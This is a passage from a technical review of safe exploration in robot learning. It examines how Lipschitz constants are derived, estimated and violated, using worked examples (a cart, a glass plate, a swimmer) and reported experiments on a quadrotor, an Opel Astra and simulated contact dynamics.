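| 1.4 | 11 | 70 | 2,089 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 121 | 29,524 | about 1.7 billion |

If the model is off by 1 millimetre per step and L = 1.1, the robot will be at most 16 millimetres from its predicted position after ten steps. If L = 2, the gap can exceed a metre after ten steps and a kilometre after twenty. These are worst cases, in which every error pushes in the most harmful direction. Real errors usually cancel to some extent, but a guarantee must hold even when they don't.

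Shorter steps don't help much. If L is 1.1 for a step of a tenth of a second, it is about 1.05 for a step half as long, but the robot then needs twice as many steps to cover the same time, so the total stretching is the same.

A controller that reacts to the state can greatly reduce the growth of errors, but separate constants for the dynamics and the controller may hide this. Suppose the next state is 2s + a, where s is the state and a is the action. Without control, the gap between any two states doubles at each step. If the controller chooses a = −1.5s, the next state is 0.5s, so every gap halves and the error factor never reaches 2. But someone who knows only that the dynamics have constant 2 in the state and 1 in the action, and that the controller has constant 1.5, must allow for gaps to grow by a factor of 2 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5 at each step. Over ten steps, the error factor is then about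 110,000. The constants limit the size of each effect but don't give its direction, so the calculation adds two effects that oppose each other.

The other remedy is to observe exactly where the robot has landed after every action, as Bıyık and colleagues do, so that the gap goes back to zero each time. The robot then only has to make sure that every place where it might land has a way back. This works if the robot can measure its own state precisely and has time to stop and compute after each step.

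### Checking one step for a whole region

Berkenkamp and colleagues also avoid long predictions, by looking for a region that the controller never lets the robot leave. To show that a region has this property, they use the Lyapunov function v from the first section, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. The region consists of all states where v is at most some number c. If v falls at every step from every state in the region, a robot that starts there stays there and eventually settles at the target. They therefore need to check only one step from each state, however many steps the robot takes.

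The region contains infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check only the states on a grid and use a Lipschitz bound to cover the rest. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and let L_Δ be the Lipschitz constant for the change in v over one step, which was 9 in the first section's example. The change at any state differs from the change at its nearest grid point by at most L_Δ · τ. So if the GP's most pessimistic prediction still has v falling by more than L_Δ · τ at every grid point, v falls everywhere in the region.

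With L_Δ = 9 and τ = 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.09 at each grid point. A grid ten times finer cuts this to 0.009, but a pendulum's state has two dimensions, angle and speed, so the finer grid needs a hundred times as many points. Close to the target, the check can't succeed on any grid of this kind, because v is smaller than the required fall and can't go below zero. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a controller known to work in a small region around the target, and count the condition as met there.

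During learning, the robot tries the action with the most uncertain outcome, as long as the next state is sure to lie inside the region. At the edge of the region, it goes back to the current controller, which steers it inwards. The new data improve the model of the dynamics, which allows a better controller and a larger region.

Their test was a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover from a large tilt. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. The pendulum never fell, and after 50 measurements the learned controller, a small neural network, performed much better than the initial one. The certified region had also grown while staying inside the true one.

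The full theory uses L both to fill the gaps in the grid and to extend safety to untried actions. In the test, Berkenkamp and colleagues used L only for the gaps and relied on the GP's intervals for untried actions. They set these intervals at 2 standard deviations, having found the theoretical ones too conservative. This weakens the guarantee, because the narrower intervals cover each state separately and not the whole region at once. They also replaced the single constant for v with local ones, which made exploration much faster and left the guarantee intact.

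### Planning in continuous space

Work since 2024 has kept these ingredients and applied them to more realistic motion. SAGEMPC, the main algorithm in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, plans curved paths for vehicles in continuous space. It assumes the dynamics are known and learns a safety function, such as one describing where the obstacles are. Each plan must lead to a useful measurement and then end in a known safe set, so the vehicle always has a way back. For a car, the safe set can be every certified place where it can stand still, so getting back may only require enough room to brake.

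Some machines don't allow this. The paper gives the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction, with an unsafe zone somewhere ahead of it. Finding where the zone begins would require moving close to it, and the pendulum could not then back away. The paper therefore excludes such machines from its proof that SAGEMPC explores everything it safely can.

The basic algorithm relies on the GP and a bound on the RKHS norm, so it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the safety function. Only a variant called SAGEMPC-L_q adds the constant, in the way the previous section described.

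The experimenters tested the variants on a simulated one-wheeled robot, with four runs in each of 10 random environments, and no variant broke the safety requirement. Replanning after every measurement was faster than returning to the start each time. Adding L was faster still, though it helped less when the robot only had to reach a goal than when it had to explore everything. The experimenters supplied the true L and drew the unknown safety functions from a GP, so the model suited the environments by construction. SAGEMPC without L then drove a simulated car in three harder environments, again without a violation. The slowest plan took about a quarter of a second to compute.

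The proof covers every moment of a trajectory, but the program checks safety at only 80 points along it for the one-wheeled robot and 25 for the car. The trajectory could therefore touch an obstacle between two safe points.

A Lipschitz constant L can close this gap. If the margin is at least m at both ends of a stretch of length s, every point of the stretch is within s/2 of one end, so the margin never drops below m − L · s/2. With L = 0.5 per metre and checks 40 centimetres apart, a margin of 0.1 at each check makes the whole path safe. The slack in Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid serves the same purpose as this margin. SAGEMPC requires only that the margin at each check isn't negative, which doesn't guarantee safety between checks.

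Research on finite MDPs has also continued. The 2026 algorithm of Murali and colleagues needs a Lipschitz constant for the safety function. With their value of 0.08 and their threshold of about −0.55, exact measurements on level ground would certify everything within almost 7 units of distance. This is far more than the calculation for SafeMDP's rover allows, so the certification depends heavily on whether 0.08 is valid.

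Vignola and colleagues' sampling-based method, also from 2026, relies mainly on its prior model. The method limits only the average cost of an episode, so a designer who can't tolerate a single crash would need a stricter one.

### How far can safe exploration get?

Most of these methods alternate between collecting data where it is safe and using the data to enlarge the safe region. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) ask where this process ends. In their setting, the safety requirement is known but the dynamics are not. For example, a car must not hit a wall, but how it will respond to steering on ice is unknown.

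Their model lists, for each state and action, every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs from which the robot can stay safe forever, whichever of the possible next states occurs. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model. It then uses data from inside that zone to rule out some of the listed next states. This can enlarge the zone, which provides more data. The zone never shrinks and the list never gets longer, so with finitely many states and actions the process must stop. At that point the zone is the largest the model allows, and more data from inside it would not make the model more precise.

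The second step uses the Lipschitz assumption. Inside the zone, the robot can try everything and record what happens. Outside it, SEE removes a possible next state if no function with constant L could include it and still fit the rest of the list. Bıyık and colleagues' rule compares each untried move only with observed ones. SEE is stricter because it also checks whether the possible results of all the untried moves are consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues show that doing this check exactly is as hard as the clique problem, a standard computer science problem with no known fast general method. Their practical version uses a faster test that removes fewer possibilities.

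The user supplies L, which should be at least the true Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. A lower value could rule out the true outcome of an action, and the robot would then plan as if that outcome were impossible. On classic control tasks, Yang and colleagues report no safety violations and convergence within a few rounds.

The final zone can still be smaller than the truly safe one. If the process stops with some uncertainty left, more data from inside the zone will not remove it. With a larger L, more possibilities fit the data, so the robot may stop earlier.

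Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that safe exploration needs some such assumption. They show that a zone which is already the largest under its model can grow only if the model becomes more precise about some action outside the zone. Since all the data come from inside, something has to connect those data to the outside action, and they conclude that the dynamics must be continuous in some way. The first part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion is a little too strong, because the connection need not be continuity. For example, a robot on a tiled floor might have a model that correctly treats all red tiles as alike. One safe trial on a red tile would then make the model more precise about red tiles on the far side of the room, even if the tiles next to them behaved completely differently.

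## Where robotics gets its constants

The methods in the last two sections need someone to supply L. For many robots a moderate value is plausible, because a machine with mass can't respond abruptly.

The acceleration a motor produces is its force divided by the mass it moves. If it can push with at most 10 newtons and moves 2 kilograms, the speed changes by at most 5 metres per second each second. Position changes only through speed, so it changes more gradually still. This limits how much a robot can change from one moment to the next, but an engineer tuning a controller needs the Lipschitz constant L to limit how much the outcome of a whole run can change from one setting to another.

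Physics limits how much a small change in settings can change a robot's tracking error, which is the distance between where the robot is and where it should be. Suppose two 2-kilogram robots start in the same state with slightly different settings, and the forces on them never differ by more than 0.1 newton. After one second, their speeds differ by at most 0.05 metres per second and their positions by at most 2.5 centimetres, so their tracking errors also differ by at most 2.5 centimetres. The gap could keep growing in a longer run, but drag counteracts this by slowing the faster robot more. Motor limits also help, because if both settings demand more force than the motor can deliver, it pushes equally hard with either. These bounds assume that the robots don't hit anything. The next section discusses collisions.

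### Deriving L for a cart on a rail

A cart of mass m sits on a rail, one metre from its target. The controller pushes it towards the target with a force of k newtons for each metre of remaining distance, where k is the gain, and friction resists with c newtons for each metre per second of speed. The cart creeps up to the target if the gain is low, but shoots past and swings back if the gain is high. Overshooting too far is unsafe because the cart might hit a wall.

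The standard solution for a damped mass gives the overshoot in metres as

exp(−πc / √(4mk − c²))

when 4mk is larger than c², and zero otherwise. For a cart of 1 kilogram with c = 2, this simplifies to exp(−π/√(k − 1)) for gains above 1. Differentiating it gives the slope, and writing s for π/√(k − 1) turns the slope into

s³ · e^(−s) / (2π²).

This expression is largest at s = 3, where it equals about 0.068. The steepest point is therefore at a gain of about 2.1, and L is 6.8 centimetres of overshoot per unit of gain.

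| Gain (newtons per metre) | Overshoot (cm) | Slope (cm per unit of gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35.1 | 2.0 |

A bound of 7 is therefore valid for every gain from 0 to 10, and it is also usable. Suppose the wall is 30 centimetres beyond the target and the engineer tests a gain of 2. The cart overshoots by 4.3 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 25.7 centimetres, and the bound certifies every gain up to about 5.6. The cart would actually reach the wall at a gain of about 7.8.

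An engineer who knew m and c exactly could calculate the overshoot directly and wouldn't need to learn anything. In practice, the engineer knows only a range for each. For a general cart, L is 6.8 · 4m/c² centimetres per unit of gain. If the mass is at most 1.5 kilograms and c is at least 1.6, a bound of 16 holds for every cart in that range, and the same test certifies gains up to 3.6 instead of 5.6. Friction matters most because halving c quadruples L.

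The derived bound is reliable only if the model is accurate. According to the formula, the cart never overshoots by more than a metre, whatever the gain. But a real motor responds with a delay. If the gain is high enough, the delayed push arrives when the cart is already swinging back, which makes each swing larger than the last. A bound that leaves out the delay can therefore be far too low at high gains.

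Engineers can also calculate a constant for a controller they have designed, even if it is a neural network. Huang (2023) explains in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* that bounds on the network's weights give a valid but loose value. Finding a tight one is NP-hard even for simple networks, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This calculation does not give a constant for the machine being controlled.

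### Simulation and expert judgement

Fiedler and colleagues also suggest taking L from a detailed simulation, where crashes do no damage. The engineer can run the simulator over a grid of settings, including terrible ones, and use the steepest slope between neighbouring points as L.

The grid can miss the steepest part. If the engineer simulates the cart at gains of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the steepest slope between neighbours is 5.4, about 20% below the true constant. Adding a 10% safety margin raises the estimate to 6.0, which is still too low. A finer grid fixes this with little extra simulation, at least when there is only one gain to tune.

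The simulator can also differ from the machine, and a finer grid doesn't correct that error. If the simulator uses c = 2 and the real cart has c = 1.4, the true constant is about twice the simulated one. Engineers tune on hardware because they don't fully trust their simulators, so they have some reason to distrust an L computed in simulation.

Expert judgement has a different weakness. Someone who has tuned many similar controllers may know roughly how much the outcome changes across a parameter's full range, but L has to cover the steepest part of that range. For the cart, raising the gain from 0 to 10 adds 35 centimetres of overshoot, an average of 3.5 centimetres per unit of gain. The true constant is almost twice that. To estimate it, an expert would need to know how steep the steepest part is, and people who tune machines tend to avoid those settings.

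### Estimating L from the robot's own trials

The remaining source is data from the machine itself. Suppose a safety function must not fall below zero and starts at 0.8 when a dial is at 0. The function falls with a slope of 1 until the dial reaches 0.5, then with a slope of 10, so it crosses zero at 0.53. A learner that tests the dial at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5 finds a slope of exactly 1 every time. If it uses 1 as its bound, the reading of 0.3 at 0.5 seems to certify every setting up to 0.8, where the true value is −2.7.

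The method is circular. The learner could detect the steeper slope safely only by testing between 0.50 and 0.53, but it would have no reason to take such a small step unless it already assumed a slope of about 10. Any larger step would also reveal the slope, but the trial would be unsafe.

A common remedy is to multiply the steepest observed slope by a safety factor. Huang traces this estimator to Strongin's 1973 work and reports that most general-purpose methods are still based on it. In the example, the factor would have to be at least 10, and nothing in the first six readings suggests that.

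Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that noisy measurements of an unknown function also give no upper bound on its Lipschitz constant unless every input has been sampled. They do give a lower confidence bound, a number that the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability. Keslin computes this bound by looking for the smallest constant for which some function still fits the data reasonably well, and proves that it approaches the true constant as the samples fill the space.

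But safe learning needs an upper bound. Keslin suggests that lowering the confidence level makes the estimate more likely to overshoot the true constant, and so it can serve as an upper bound "in some sense". That description is generous, because a lower confidence level permits an overestimate but doesn't guarantee one. With very precise measurements, even the lowest confidence level gives only the steepest slope between sampled points, which can be less than the true constant.

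### How many samples an estimate takes

If unsafe trials did no harm, more data would eventually give a good estimate of L. Several results describe how much data that takes, which depends most on the number of inputs.

Huang proves that the number of samples any method needs to estimate the Lipschitz constant L accurately grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs, whether the measurements are exact or have Gaussian noise. He also constructs an estimator that achieves the best possible rate. Rough estimates can be much easier to get, but he warns that methods which depend on L often perform poorly with a loose value. In safe learning, a loose value makes the certified radii small.

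*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a formula for the worst case. With n random samples, the probability of missing a good estimate is at most

3 · exp(−n · κ · δ^(2q − 1)),

where q is the number of inputs, δ sets how accurate the estimate has to be, and κ is a constant that depends on q. To halve δ at the same level of confidence, the formula requires 2 times as many samples with one input, 8 times as many with two and 32 times as many with three. With six inputs the factor is 2,048.

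*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) likewise shows that estimating a Lipschitz constant from random samples becomes harder in higher dimensions, whatever the function. This is probably because the slope between two points is an average over the whole distance between them, so only a pair of nearby points can reveal a short steep stretch. But two random points in a six-dimensional unit cube, for example, are typically about 1 apart.

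One result looks far more encouraging. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates L from noisy data and asks for only

(1/ε) · ln(1/δ)

samples, where δ is now the allowed probability of failure. With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is 461 samples, however many inputs there are. The price is a weaker guarantee. The result limits the chance that a fresh sample violates the estimated bound to ε, here 1%. A cliff that random samples hit less than 1% of the time can therefore go unnoticed, and the true constant may be far above the estimate. This may be good enough for checking a model, but a robot that goes over the cliff gets no comfort from its rarity.

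These results also assume that the samples come from the whole range of inputs, usually at random. A safe learner can't sample that way because it has to avoid some of those inputs. The results apply most naturally to a simulator, where an engineer can use them to work out how many runs it takes to find the simulator's own constant.

### A quadrotor tuned without L

The best-known hardware experiments in this field didn't use a Lipschitz constant. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor. Their theory includes L, but in the experiments they used only the GP's confidence intervals, set at 2 standard deviations, because they considered a kernel more intuitive to specify than a Lipschitz constant.

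The researchers still had to choose numbers that describe how quickly the outcome can change. In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm adjusted two gains between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that included values certain to cause a crash. The researchers set the length scale to 0.05 because they thought a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make a large difference to performance. They also set the typical size of the function's variation. The ratio of this size to the length scale determines how steep the function is likely to be under the model, so it serves much the same purpose as the Lipschitz constant L but isn't a hard limit. The researchers fixed these numbers beforehand because fitting them to the data during the search could make the confidence intervals unreliable.

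A setting counted as safe if the drone did not perform much worse than it had with the initial gains. The algorithm ran 30 trials, none of them unsafe, and found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

The second experiment used a controller with two settings, a time constant τ and a damping ratio ζ. The controller was meant to make the drone behave like a damped mass. For an ideal damped mass, the overshoot depends only on ζ, so a derivation from that model would give a Lipschitz constant of zero for τ. But on the real drone, a small τ makes the controller react strongly, which amplifies measurement noise and can cause a crash.

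At first the researchers constrained only the tracking error. The algorithm moved towards smaller values of τ, which gave good tracking, until the drone crashed badly and the researchers stopped the experiment. A valid L for the tracking error wouldn't have prevented this, because the tracking error didn't measure the danger. They then added a second safety function, which limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm explored without breaking either constraint.

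The drone also learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, and then at speeds up to 1.8, again trying only safe settings. These flights suggest that a quadrotor's behaviour changes gradually enough with its settings for safe learning to work. Nobody had to supply L, so the flights are little evidence of whether an engineer could have supplied a valid one.

### An Opel Astra tuned with L

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), from RWTH Aachen University and the car-parts company ZF, describe their work in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type algorithm. Their version handles several safety functions, each with its own Lipschitz constant and noise bound, and accepts a setting only if it is certified safe for every function.

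The algorithm tuned the controller that steers an Opel Astra along a planned path. The car drove laps of a closed track with two straights and two bends, at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. There were two safety requirements:

- The car had to stay within 2 metres of its path.
- On the longest straight, the software pretended that the car was suddenly 1 metre off course, as if a gust of wind had pushed it. The car's turning rate afterwards had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. This excluded controllers that follow bends closely but oscillate on a straight.

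Stopping after every lap to wait for new settings was impractical, so the algorithm chose the next settings while the car was still driving and certified them using only data from completed laps.

In simulations before the road tests, the researchers compared their algorithm with the GP-based one from the quadrotor experiments, using 100 runs for each set-up. They estimated the constants from a grid of points and their knowledge of the controller. Neither algorithm broke a safety requirement, and their standard versions performed about equally well. The simulations therefore don't show that using L made tuning safer.

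For the real car, the researchers chose L using expert knowledge and what they had learned in simulation. They scaled each controller setting to run from 0 to 1, so a constant of 4 for the distance from the path means that moving a setting across its full range changes that distance by at most 4 metres.

| | One setting | Three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 15 | 13 |
| L for distance from the path | 4 | 10 |
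| L for turning rate | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Improvement over the run's starting point | 70% | about 28% |
| Safety violations | none | none |

In the first run, the algorithm started from a cautious setting and explored nearly the whole safe range. The best setting was close to the edge of that range. The second run started from settings chosen using the first run's results, so its 28% improvement is over a controller that was already better.

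The constants are harder to assess because Menn and colleagues give no derivation for them. For the turning rate, they used 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the real car, without explaining the change. They also kept 1.5 when they went from one free setting to three. Freeing more settings can't make the true constant smaller and often makes it larger, so 1.5 was valid in the second run only if it was already large enough in the first to cover any increase.

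Even a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 leaves little room to explore. A car that didn't turn at all would have a margin of 0.2, so no trial could certify any setting more than 0.13 away. With three settings, a ball of that radius fills about 1% of the range, and 13 trials could certify at most about 13% of it beyond the seed. Subtracting the noise bound shrinks the balls further. The second run therefore improved the controller within a small part of the range, and better settings may exist elsewhere.

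A fault in the communication protocol also sent the algorithm some false measurements during the tests. The researchers recovered the correct values from the car's logs. They regard the fault as a realistic test and conclude that the method was robust to it. However, the safety proof requires every reading to be within the noise bound of the true value. If a false reading was too high by more than that, the algorithm certified settings that the proof didn't cover. The car may then have stayed safe because the constants were higher than necessary or because the affected trials were well inside the safe region.

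The car completed 28 trials across both runs without a violation. This shows that the method is practical on a real car and that the chosen constants weren't badly wrong where the car went. It can't show that the constants were valid, because a learner whose L is too low can also finish a short run without a violation.

### How roboticists themselves rate the problem

Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned controllers or robots on real hardware. They write that, for the Lipschitz-only approach, finding an upper bound on the constant "is not trivial" in practice. They suggest a sensitivity analysis, which varies the settings and records how strongly the outcome responds, or an estimate from simulation. Menn and Trimpe, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop LoSBO, so this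 assessment comes partly from people with reason to be optimistic about the approach. The review's discussion of safe methods names only one application of the approach, the steering controller.

Using a Gaussian process (GP) instead doesn't avoid the problem. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a race car broke its safety limits because the GP's settings were wrong. They add that for a truly unknown function, it isn't always clear how to choose those settings either.

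## Where robots themselves break the assumption

The bounds in the previous section rely on two robots in nearly the same position being subject to nearly the same forces. A collision breaks that condition, because it can apply thousands of newtons to one robot and none to another a millimetre away. The Lipschitz assumption therefore fails even within robotics, wherever a robot walks, grips or collides with something.

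A walking robot that puts its foot down just inside the edge of a step stays standing, but if the foot lands slightly further out, it slips off and the robot falls. The outcome jumps at the edge, so no Lipschitz constant L is valid.

Friction causes similar jumps. Suppose a 10-kilogram crate needs a push of 100 newtons to start sliding but only 80 to keep sliding. A push just under 100 newtons doesn't move it, but a push just over 100 accelerates it with a net force of about 20 newtons, so after one second it is moving at about 2 metres per second.

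Impacts also cause jumps over time. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) explain in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* that colliding objects deform over distances and times too small to notice, so their velocities change almost instantly. They give the example of a block that lands on one corner. It tips one way if its centre of mass is slightly to the left of the corner and the other way if it is slightly to the right, so two nearly identical throws end in very different positions.

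### A finite constant that is too large to use

Real materials deform slightly, so an impact isn't strictly a discontinuity, and a finite L may exist. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (Bianchini, Halm et al., 2021) calculates L for a simulated mass that falls to the ground and stays there. The simulator advances in steps of length Δt. If the mass would end a step below the ground, the simulator instead gives it exactly the velocity that puts it on the ground.

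Ignoring gravity, a simulated mass falling at 2 metres per second can fall 1 centimetre in a 5-millisecond time step. If it starts at least 1 centimetre above the ground, its velocity after the step is still 2 metres per second, but if it starts on the ground, its velocity after the step is zero. The velocity changes by 2 metres per second over 1 centimetre of starting height, so the Lipschitz constant L is 200 per second. In general, L is 1/Δt, where Δt is the length of the step. A 1-millisecond step would make the simulation more accurate but raise L to 1,000 per second.

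A large L like this can make safe learning impractical. Suppose a robot lowers a steel fingertip towards a glass plate that breaks at 20 newtons. The learner chooses a height, moves the finger there and measures the force. The force is zero in the air. After contact it rises by 1,000 newtons for every further millimetre down, so L is 1,000 newtons per millimetre.

A reading of zero leaves a margin of 20 newtons and a certified radius of 0.02 millimetres. Many robot arms can't position a finger that precisely, and one that could would need 5,000 trials to reach the plate from 10 centimetres above it. With a foam pad that pushes back with 1 newton per millimetre, the radius would be 2 centimetres, and the finger would need only five trials.

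### How stiffness affects learning

Parmar and colleagues tested whether a neural network can learn stiff contact from data. They used the physics simulator MuJoCo to simulate a 10-centimetre cube tumbling onto the ground at three levels of contact stiffness. They trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity from slightly noisy records of its recent motion, and tuned the training separately for each stiffness level.

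| Contact | Stiffness k (N per kg per m) | How far the cube sank into the ground | Squared error of the exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100 | 40 mm | 0.003 |
| Medium | 300 | 26 mm | 0.011 |
| Hard | 2,500 | 12 mm | 0.084 |

The last column shows how well the true simulator predicted the next velocity from the noisy records. Its error was about 26 times larger for hard contact than for soft, so part of the difficulty comes from the physics. But the simulator's error accounted for only about half of the networks' training error on hard contact.

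Parmar and colleagues found that networks trained on 5,000 hard tosses were worse at predicting 50 steps ahead, about a third of a second, than those trained on 50 soft ones. They argue that deep learning tends to fit the smoothest curve through the data, which rounds off the sharp changes. A learner whose L is too low similarly underestimates how sharply outcomes can change.

The experiment covered one simulated object with no motors, and it measured prediction errors, not safety violations. It probably understates the problem, because even the hard cube sank 12 millimetres into the ground. For a cube of 0.37 kilograms, that implies a contact stiffness of roughly 1 newton per millimetre, about the same as the foam pad's. This stiffness setting was close to MuJoCo's default. An engineer who used it to estimate L for the glass plate could get a value a thousand times too low.

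Networks can learn contact better if its structure is built into them. The model in *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distances between objects and how their surfaces meet, both of which vary smoothly even when the velocity jumps. It learned realistic impacts and sticking from 60 seconds of real data.

*Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (Allen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) goes further and argues that networks need no contact-specific assumptions. Its general-purpose networks represent objects as connected points. Trained on only 8 to 16 recorded tosses, they predicted a real cube's motion more accurately than highly engineered simulators.

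These results are good evidence that neural networks can learn at least some contact dynamics. But they don't provide a bound for safe exploration, because a model can predict most tosses well and still misplace the boundary where the outcome changes.

### Judging a place before reaching it

The finger's task would be easy with a sensor that measures the gap to the plate. The gap shrinks by 1 millimetre for every millimetre the finger descends, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, however stiff the glass is. Force measurements help little because they stay at zero until contact.

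Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021), in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, apply a similar idea to moving robots. They object that GP-based safe exploration usually lets the robot measure safety only where it is, so it has to assume that nearby places are about equally safe. This often isn't true, since on a road, for example, an empty spot can be right next to a pedestrian.

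Their method, SPO-LF, assumes that the robot can see some features of the places around it, such as how far each one is from an obstacle. Each state s has a list of features φ(s), and its safety is

g(s) = μ(φ(s) · θ),

where θ is an unknown list of weights and μ is a known increasing function. The robot estimates θ from noisy safety measurements in the states it visits, then uses the estimate to predict the safety of every state it can see. The prediction comes with a confidence interval, which is narrow if the robot has already visited states with similar features. A state counts as safe if the lower end of its interval is above the threshold and the robot can get there and back through safe states. States out of sight count as unsafe.

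With this method, neighbouring states can have completely different safety values. Wachi and colleagues say that this removes the Lipschitz assumption, but it only removes it for location. If M is the steepest slope of μ, which they assume is finite, then

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ M · ‖θ‖ · ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖.

Safety is therefore still Lipschitz when the metric compares features instead of positions. The model is a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz bound because it fixes the form of the relationship between features and safety. This lets the robot use a measurement from one street to judge another. But if black ice and wet asphalt have the same features, the robot will treat them as equally safe.

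Wachi and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every visited state is safe. The proof requires enough varied measurements before exploration starts. They suggest supplying these in advance or collecting them within a large initial set of states known to be safe.

The first test of SPO-LF used a 25-by-25 grid with randomly generated features and weights. The robot saw a 7-by-7 block of cells in front of it and received 10 safety measurements in advance. SPO-LF took no unsafe actions and reached a nearly optimal reward. A learner that used the same kind of model but ignored safety averaged 3.4 unsafe actions, and one that moved at random averaged 49.

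The GP method that relied on location also took no unsafe actions, but Wachi and colleagues don't list it among the methods that reached a nearly optimal reward. The test therefore only partly supports their objection, since the older method stayed safe but seems to have been less useful. The comparison also favoured SPO-LF, because the experimenters generated the safety values from exactly the kind of model it assumes.

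The second test, in the Safety-Gym simulator, was less tailored. A robot had to reach a goal without entering any randomly placed hazards. Its features came from a simulated laser scanner that measured distances to the goal and hazards, and it received 40 measurements in advance. Over 200 runs, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions. Three deep learning methods earned comparable rewards but made unsafe moves while learning. Those methods aim for a weaker form of safety, limiting only the total expected penalty for unsafe moves.

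A laser scanner that detects every hazard is close to an ideal source of features. The experimenters also had to divide the continuous world into a 50-by-50 grid of cells for SPO-LF. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still far from practical for real tasks with continuous states and actions.

### Value functions that jump without any contact

Some learning methods assume that a value function is Lipschitz. This function gives the total future reward a robot can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, argue that in common control tasks this function often isn't Lipschitz, even if the motion is smooth.

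Their example is a swimmer in a river who wants to reach position 1. Suppose the swimmer gains at most 0.1 per step against the current, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The swimmer needs one step from position 0.9, so the value there is 1. Just short of 0.9, the swimmer needs two steps, so the value drops to 0.9. It drops again, to 0.81, just short of 0.8. The value function has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps at these positions.

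Similar jumps arise in many tasks where a robot moves in steps towards a goal. Random disturbances can turn the jumps into slopes, but Gottesman and colleagues show that these can still be very steep. This matters when safety depends on the result of a whole run, such as whether a robot reaches its charger before the battery runs out, but not when the safety function is something like the slope of the ground.

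### Ignoring changes over short distances

From far enough away, the swimmer's staircase looks like a gentle slope. Gottesman and colleagues capture this with coarse-grained smoothness. They choose a length α and define L_α as the smallest number such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L_α · d(x, y) whenever d(x, y) ≥ α.

L_α excludes pairs of points closer together than α. If f is bounded, L_α is finite for every positive α, even if f jumps. For the swimmer, L_α is 10 if α is 0.01, because a jump of 0.1 can occur within that distance. It falls to 1.9 if α is 0.1 and to about 0.9 if α is 0.5.

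A learner can still infer something about nearby points. Suppose x is closer than α to a tested point y. The learner picks a third point z at distance α from x, on the far side from y. The definition limits the change from y to z and then from z to x, which gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L_α · (d(x, y) + 2α).

With α = 0.1 and L_α = 1.9, the value at a point 0.12 away from a test can differ from the tested value by at most 0.23. At a point only 0.02 away, it can differ by as much as 0.42, because the function may jump between that point and the test.

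In principle, a learner could use these bounds to certify safety. If a tested point has a margin of 0.3, every point between 0.1 and about 0.16 away is safe, but closer points might not be. The certified region is therefore a ring, with an uncertified gap between it and the tested point. An engineer tuning a dial could jump to the ring, and good enough readings there might certify the gap. A robot that has to travel through the gap to reach the ring could not do this.

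Gottesman and colleagues aim to help a learner find high rewards faster, and they don't claim any safety guarantee. They prove that if L_α is at most half of L, using L_α in an existing algorithm reduces regret in the early episodes. Regret is the payoff lost during learning compared with the best fixed choice. They also ran another algorithm on the river task with a range of values in place of L. It did best with a value of about 1, close to the overall slope of the staircase. Larger values made it explore too much, and smaller ones made it explore poorly.

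*Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, discusses this substitution of L_α for L in the ordinary formula. The resulting bounds can be wrong by up to 2αL_α, or 0.38 in the example. That may be acceptable when an error only reduces the reward, but in safe exploration it could lead to a point on the wrong side of a cliff being certified as safe.

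A learner can get an upper bound on L_α from samples, which it can't do for L, but it must also know a limit on how much f can change between neighbouring points. The samples also have to cover the whole domain, including its unsafe parts.

Gottesman and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no samples. They assume that the robot can get from any state to any other within a certain distance in a few steps. For the swimmer, who can cover 0.1 in one step, their formula gives L_0.1 ≤ 2, close to the true value of 1.9. But the assumption excludes states that a robot can't leave, such as the crater floor or a crash, which are the states that safe exploration has to avoid.

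### Local constants

In the finger example, the learner has to take steps of 0.02 millimetres from the start, even though the force doesn't change in the air, because a single L covers the whole path, including the glass. Separate constants for separate regions would avoid this. If a path covers a distance a in a region with constant L₁ and then b in a region with constant L₂, the safety value can fall by at most L₁a + L₂b.

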